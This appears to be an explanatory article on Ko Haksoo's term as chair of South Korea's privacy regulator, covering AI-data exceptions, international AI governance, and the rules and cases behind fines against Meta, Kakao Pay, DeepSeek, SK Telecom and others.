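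The argument works well for safeguards that cost little and reassure customers. It helps less when a safeguard makes the data less useful, because someone still has to decide how much protection to give up. AI training often involves this choice. For example, blurring faces protects pedestrians but may make a video less useful for training a delivery robot. In February 2024 the PIPC planned to let companies use original video through the regulatory sandbox if they took safety measures.

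A bill to create a broader exception for AI development reached the National Assembly on 13 March 2025, during Ko's term. The Assembly passed such an exception on 20 August 2026, more than ten months after he left. It lets organisations use original personal data for AI development without consent, even if they collected it for another purpose, provided the PIPC approves (Min, 2026, *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*).

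The main objection is that the regulator's approval replaces the individual's decision. Someone who gave a shop an address for a delivery did not agree to help train a model. The objection resembles Kyungsin Park's complaint about contact tracing, that collection mattered more than disclosure, because safeguards on a finished model do not give people back the choice of whether to contribute their data.

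The PIPC replies in *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) that some AI systems cannot work well with pseudonymised or anonymised data. It cites voice phishing prevention and self-driving robots, projects that had needed original recordings or video under the sandbox. The law allows the exception only when pseudonymised or anonymised data would be inadequate or the development serves the public interest. Organisations must disclose their use of the exception, and must assess the risks if they process sensitive data or official identity numbers. These conditions limit the exception, but they also require a small agency to make many difficult judgements, and people who never gave consent would have to trust it to make them well.

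### The United Nations and the Global Privacy Assembly

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose Ko for a new advisory body on AI. Its 39 members were chosen from about 2,000 candidates, according to Asia Economy's *UN Appoints Go Hak-su, Chair of the Personal Information Protection Commission*. Ko said some people wanted a formal system like the International Atomic Energy Agency, while others preferred a very loose arrangement. He hoped to mediate between the countries that lead in AI and those that mainly use it. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue between governments, but did not recommend a new international agency at that stage.

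Ko also worked through the Global Privacy Assembly, an association of 137 privacy authorities from 89 countries. Its members unanimously chose South Korea in October 2023 to host the 2025 meeting, the first in the country and the second in Asia. The PIPC held the meeting in September 2025, with AI in daily life as its theme.

On 31 October 2024, alongside that year's assembly meeting, Ko and the European justice commissioner also discussed South Korean recognition of the European Union's privacy protection. The EU had recognised South Korea's in 2021. In *Joint Press Statement*, Ko and Reynders (2024) credited the reform of PIPA with making South Korean recognition possible.

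South Korea recognised the EU's data protection as equivalent to its own in September 2025, so organisations can send most personal data there without separate consent. The decision excludes resident registration numbers and personal credit information, Asia Economy reported. The PIPC will begin reviewing the decision three months before 15 September 2028 and can revoke it if European protection falls short.

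## Fines, data breaches and the return to the university

In the inaugural speech in which he promised tough action on leaks, Ko also said that data breaches, data misuse and the sale of personal data on the dark web were all increasing, as Lee reported. The PIPC could already fine companies, and eleven months after the speech, the 2023 amendment to PIPA raised the maximum fine.

### How large a fine can be

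Before the amendment, a fine could not exceed 3 per cent of the revenue related to the violation, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). The amendment changed the limit to 3 per cent of total revenue. However, the PIPC must subtract sales unrelated to the violation, according to the English text of the law from Prighter, a compliance firm. If a company refuses without good reason to hand over its sales figures, the PIPC may use the company's gross sales instead.

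The implementing decree, in Prighter's *Criteria for Calculation of Penalty Surcharges*, bases total sales on average annual sales over the three business years before the violation. Sales count as unrelated to the violation if the product has nothing to do with personal data. They also count as unrelated if the PIPC accepts, from evidence such as the company's own figures, that the violation did not affect them directly or indirectly.

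Suppose a company has annual sales of 10 trillion won, of which 1 trillion comes from the service that leaked data. Under the old rule, the maximum fine was 3 per cent of 1 trillion won, or 30 billion. Under the new rule, the maximum starts at 3 per cent of 10 trillion, or 300 billion. If the company persuades the PIPC that 4 trillion won of its sales are unrelated, the maximum falls to 180 billion. If it can show this for all 9 trillion won from its other businesses, the maximum is 30 billion again. The amendment therefore matters most to companies whose businesses share customer data or computer systems, because they will find it hardest to separate their sales.

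The law also exempts a company from a fine for a leak if it had taken all the necessary safety measures, which strengthens the incentive to spend on security. In the earlier example, a 100 million won upgrade saved only 75 million won a year in expected fines. If the upgrade also brings the company up to the legal standard, its expected fines fall from 150 million won to zero, so it has a reason to buy the upgrade. The exemption creates this incentive only if companies can tell in advance what the standard requires.

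### Google and Meta

The PIPC imposed its best-known fines on foreign companies about three weeks before Ko took office. On 14 September 2022 it fined Google 69.2 billion won and Meta 30.8 billion won for using people's activity on other websites and apps to personalise advertisements without valid consent, according to Asia Economy's *Personalized Ads Using Personal Data Without User Consent*. The investigation had begun in February 2021. Ko led the agency while it defended the fines in court. The Seoul Administrative Court upheld both on 22 January 2025, as South Korea's Ministry of Justice announced in *The PIPC Wins Lawsuits against Google and Meta* (2025).

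A second Meta case does fall within Ko's term. On 5 November 2024 the PIPC announced penalties of 21.6 billion won against the company after a four-year investigation. Meta had collected the religion, political views and same-sex marital status of about 980,000 South Korean Facebook users without proper consent, according to Asia Economy's *Meta Fined 21.6 Billion Won for Sharing Sensitive Information*. Some of this came from users' profiles. Meta also analysed the pages they liked and the advertisements they clicked on, as DataGuidance reports. It shared sensitive information with thousands of advertisers. The PIPC also found that Meta had broken the rules on security and on people's access to their own data.

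OpenAI received a much smaller sanction in 2023 over a leak that exposed the credit card numbers and other personal information of about 600 users in South Korea.

### Kakao Pay, Apple and Alipay

On the day the court upheld the Google and Meta fines, the PIPC decided a case about the payment app Kakao Pay. Apple wanted to know whether customers paying through Kakao Pay were likely to have enough money for their App Store purchases. Alipay, a payment company, calculated a score for each customer.

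According to the PIPC's decision summary (2025), Kakao Pay sent Alipay data on all its users three times between April and July 2018 so that Alipay could build the scoring model. These data included scrambled phone numbers and email addresses, account balances, and the number of recent payments and transfers. Kakao Pay then sent data every day from June 2019 to May 2024, covering about 40 million people in total. Fewer than 20 per cent of the users had Apple devices, but Kakao Pay sent everyone's data, including those of Android users who could not have used the service.

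The PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won for sending the data abroad without consent. Apple received a fine of 2.4 billion won and a penalty of 2.2 million won for failing to tell users about Alipay's role. Alipay paid nothing but had to destroy the scoring model. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* warned multinational companies that careless transfers could now cost them "both cash and code". Destroying a model built on unlawful data stops a company from continuing to profit from it, which a fine alone may not do.

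### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, makes a chatbot app that was briefly the most downloaded on the iPhone. The PIPC announced an investigation on 7 February 2025, and DeepSeek suspended the service in South Korea on 15 February. The company had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States over the previous month, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

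The PIPC published its findings on DeepSeek on 24 April. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), an official said that other chatbots, such as ChatGPT, also send data abroad, but that DeepSeek had neither informed its users nor obtained their permission. The agency recommended that DeepSeek delete the data and correct its practices. It said it might open a formal investigation if the company refused, according to Lee (2025), in *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea*. DeepSeek accepted some of the recommendations, published a privacy policy in Korean and resumed downloads on 28 April. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* dates the end of the case to 27 November 2025, after Ko had left.

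The PIPC had used a similar procedure in early 2024 to examine language models from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Naver. Such a review is faster than a full investigation and can correct a service while it is still new. The PIPC published its findings on DeepSeek a little over three months after the first transfers, but the company paid no fine for the transfers.

### The SK Telecom breach

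The largest case of Ko's term concerned SK Telecom, a mobile carrier. In April 2025 hackers stole data on 23,244,649 users, including phone numbers, subscriber numbers and the secret keys that identify a SIM card to the network. A criminal could use such a key to clone a customer's SIM card. The PIPC's account, which Asia Economy's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion Won* (2025) sets out in detail, goes back almost nine years:

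- In October 2016 a security patch came out for a known flaw in an operating system. SK Telecom installed the flawed system the next month and left it unpatched until April 2025.
- In August 2021 hackers entered the internal network and installed malicious programs.
- In February 2022 SK Telecom found that hackers had accessed the server holding its subscriber database, but did not check for unusual traffic or further malicious programs.
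- In June 2022 the hackers installed more of these programs in the customer authentication system.
- On 18 April 2025 they copied the subscriber data and sent it out of the network.

The hackers could reach the database from the internet because SK Telecom ran its public-facing and internal systems as a single network. It kept passwords for its management servers in unencrypted files, and the database required no password. It also stored more than 26 million SIM keys without encryption, although it knew that its rivals LG Uplus and KT had encrypted theirs, LG Uplus since 2011 and KT since 2014. The company's chief privacy officer had no understanding of how this part of the network handled personal data.

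On 27 August 2025 the PIPC fined SK Telecom 134.791 billion won, the largest penalty it had ever imposed. It added 9.6 million won for telling customers too late, and ordered the company to review its systems and give the privacy officer authority over all its personal data. Ko said the PIPC had chosen its highest category, "very serious", because the weaknesses were widespread and had lasted for years. SK Telecom challenged the fine in the Seoul Administrative Court in early 2026, a day before the deadline.

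### Why breaches recur

Ko put much of the blame on management. In his exit interview with Asia Economy, he said records showed that a junior SK Telecom employee had reported the vulnerability for years, but that nobody higher up had made a decision. He also pointed to low spending on security, which he said companies tend to cut when they have not had a major breach. As of December 2023, South Korean companies' investment in information security equalled 6.1 per cent of their investment in information technology, compared with 11.6 per cent in the United States.

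The ignored warnings explain the SK Telecom case better than the spending gap does, because several of the company's mistakes would have been cheap to avoid. The patch already existed, and the management servers did not need to be connected to the subscriber database. The ignored warnings also fit Ko's call for companies to recognise privacy officers' expertise and support their careers, since a warning is of little use if the person who receives it cannot order repairs.

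Ko said the PIPC was considering higher fines for companies with repeated breaches. This would put the most pressure on companies that have just had a leak, when their managers are already paying attention, and less on companies with poor security that have not yet had one.

### Disputes over the fines

SK Telecom said it regretted that the PIPC had not taken its customer protection measures into account. Critics called the fine inconsistent with earlier ones, according to The Korea Times' *SK Telecom fined $97 mil. over April data breach* (2025). Google had used personal data without consent for its own profit but paid about half as much. Kakao had paid 15.1 billion won over a leak from its open chat rooms, and LG Uplus 6.8 billion won over a breach that critics considered similar.

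The PIPC's litigation team replied that legal and accounting experts had made sure the decision was lawful, according to *Commission's Litigation Team* in Asia Economy. Song Kyunghee, who succeeded Ko, later rejected the argument that SK Telecom had made no improper gain from the leak. Song said fines for large leaks hold companies responsible for managing data badly. The PIPC also fined Google before the amendment raised the maximum, which weakens the comparison between the two cases.

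The fine came to about 1.4 per cent of the relevant sales, less than half the legal maximum, according to 박 (2026), in *KT 과징금 부과율 0.9%…'매우 중대한 위반' 피했다*. Before the decision, some people in the industry had expected a fine of more than 300 billion won, and others about 100 billion.

Consistency became an issue again in July 2026, when the PIPC under Song fined KT 54 billion won, or about 0.9 per cent of its relevant sales. Hackers had used fake base stations to take data on 16,647 KT customers and made unauthorised payments worth about 240 million won from 368 of them. The PIPC rated the breach "serious", one step below SK Telecom's rating, although SK Telecom's fine was not based on any such theft. An official explained that KT's leak was much smaller and did not include authentication data, and that KT had quickly compensated its customers (안, 2026, *'개인정보 유출' SKT 1348억, KT 540억*).

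Dividing each fine by the number of people affected shows how little the amounts depend on that number:

| Company | Decision | People affected | Fine | Fine per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | November 2024 | 980,000 | 21.6 billion won | 22,000 won |
| Kakao Pay | January 2025 | 40 million | 5.97 billion won | 150 won |
| SK Telecom | August 2025 | 23.2 million | 134.8 billion won | 5,800 won |
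| KT | July 2026 | 16,647 | 54 billion won | 3.2 million won |

Some of this variation makes sense, since a person's religion is more sensitive than a scrambled phone number. But it arises mainly because the law ties the maximum fine to sales. The law also requires the PIPC to consider the number of victims and the damage they suffer, but a large company with a small leak can still pay far more per victim than a small company with a large one. In the standard economic model, the fine should depend on the harm and the chance of escaping punishment. Sales are a poor measure of either, although tying fines to sales keeps them large enough to matter to a big company.

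TelecomTV's *SK Telecom fined, slammed by regulator over data breach* called the record fine "a drop in the ocean" compared with the company's costs, lost revenue and damaged reputation. SK Telecom had already announced a 700 billion won security plan and a 500 billion won plan to protect customers. Even if SK Telecom had been certain of a 134.8 billion won fine, avoiding it would not have justified the security plan on financial grounds alone, though it would have justified installing a patch.

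SK Telecom's fine was the record for less than a year. In June 2026 the PIPC fined the online retailer Coupang more than three times as much for violations that included a breach affecting more than 37 million users. Money Today (2026) gives the penalty as 624.6 billion won, while The Korea Times' *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine* (2026) puts the fine that Coupang challenged in court at 423 billion won.

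The PIPC's speed varied, as did its fines. It decided the SK Telecom case in about four months, but it fined Meta more than two and a half years after the company stopped collecting the sensitive data in March 2022. Kakao Pay's daily transfers continued for almost five years, and the PIPC began investigating only after press reports. The shortage of staff and money that Ko regretted in December 2023 also affected the PIPC's court cases against large technology companies. Long lawsuits leave a small agency with fewer people to start new investigations.

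### Departure and the prevention bureau

Ko stepped down on 2 October 2025, at the end of his three-year term. President Lee Jae-myung named Song Kyunghee as his successor the same day, and her term began on 7 October. Song had directed software and AI policy as a senior official at the science ministry, and then headed a research centre on trustworthy AI at Sungkyunkwan University, according to Asia Economy's *Song Kyunghee, First Female Director-General at the Ministry of Science and ICT*.

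In his last days in office, Ko called for a permanent "prevention bureau" within the PIPC to help companies settle legal questions before they launched new services, and to work to prevent leaks. Several departments shared these tasks because the agency lacked the budget and organisation for a separate bureau. With its own staff, the bureau would be less likely to lose people to urgent investigations.

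Song has taken up the aim. Money Today's August 2026 profile, *Song Kyung-hee, Chairperson of the Personal Information Protection Commission*, describes a shift from punishing leaks to preventing them, but does not mention a new bureau. In July 2026 the PIPC announced a support scheme to reduce privacy risks and legal uncertainty for AI developers (방, 2026, *개보위, AI개발 리스크 해소 '안심 지원 체계' 구축*). The scheme covers much of what Ko wanted the bureau to do for companies.

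### Back at the university

Ko teaches law and economics, data privacy and AI law at Seoul National University. He is a fellow at the Future of Privacy Forum and an emeritus fellow of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He also advises a South Korean council of chief privacy officers.

His main published account of his time in office is an essay for the forum's blog. Ko, in *Innovation and Data Privacy Are Not Natural Enemies*, argues that the main obstacle for companies is often uncertainty about whether a lawful way to use data exists, and not privacy protection itself. A regulator can reduce this uncertainty without weakening the safeguards. Besides the prior adequacy review, Ko describes two other ways of doing so:

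- A **no-action letter** promises that the PIPC will not take enforcement action if a project meets stated conditions. It is simpler than a prior adequacy review. The PIPC introduced these letters in November 2025, after Ko had left, and issued the first in December to an international research project using pseudonymised health data of patients who had died.
- A **personal data innovation zone** is a highly secure facility in which researchers have more freedom than usual. They can keep data for up to five years, with possible renewal, and reuse them. Seven organisations, including the national statistics office and the National Cancer Center, have qualified to run one.

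Ko recognises that companies may be afraid to show their plans to an agency that can fine them. He says the regulator must consistently signal that it will not use what companies share against them. That promise is hard to keep if a company's plans reveal a serious past violation, because the agency would have to choose between its credibility with companies and its duty to the people whose data they hold.

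The essay shows that companies and researchers have used these schemes, but it does not estimate how many projects uncertainty had been holding back. The people whose data are involved also take little part in the procedures it describes. In a prior adequacy review, for example, the company proposes the safeguards and the PIPC judges them. Ko says safeguards must also be credible to those people, and that credibility depends heavily on the regulator's expertise.

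*Protecting patient privacy in tabular synthetic health data*, a 2025 article by Ko and others in *npj Digital Medicine*, also deals with health data and takes a regulator's perspective. Synthetic data are artificial records that a computer program generates to imitate the patterns in real ones. A hospital could share a table of invented patients in which age and illness are related much as they are among its real patients. But the program may reproduce a real record too closely, especially that of someone with a rare disease. In his essay, Ko describes the PIPC's procedure for such data, which includes testing their safety and usefulness before anyone uses them.

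In his exit interview, Ko predicted that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, would come into wide use in early 2026 and raise the next complex privacy issues. An agent that books a trip, for example, may need its user's calendar, messages and payment details, and may pass some of them to several companies. Notice and consent requires explaining all of this to the user in advance, which would be hard.

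The International Bar Association's *Speaker details* lists Ko as a keynote speaker at a conference in Seoul on 12 November 2026. His listed subject is "sovereign AI" in Washington, Beijing and the rest of Asia, meaning efforts by countries to develop AI under their own control. The talk's title begins "Beyond the Brussels effect". The Brussels effect is the spread of European rules that occurs when companies find it easier to follow them everywhere.
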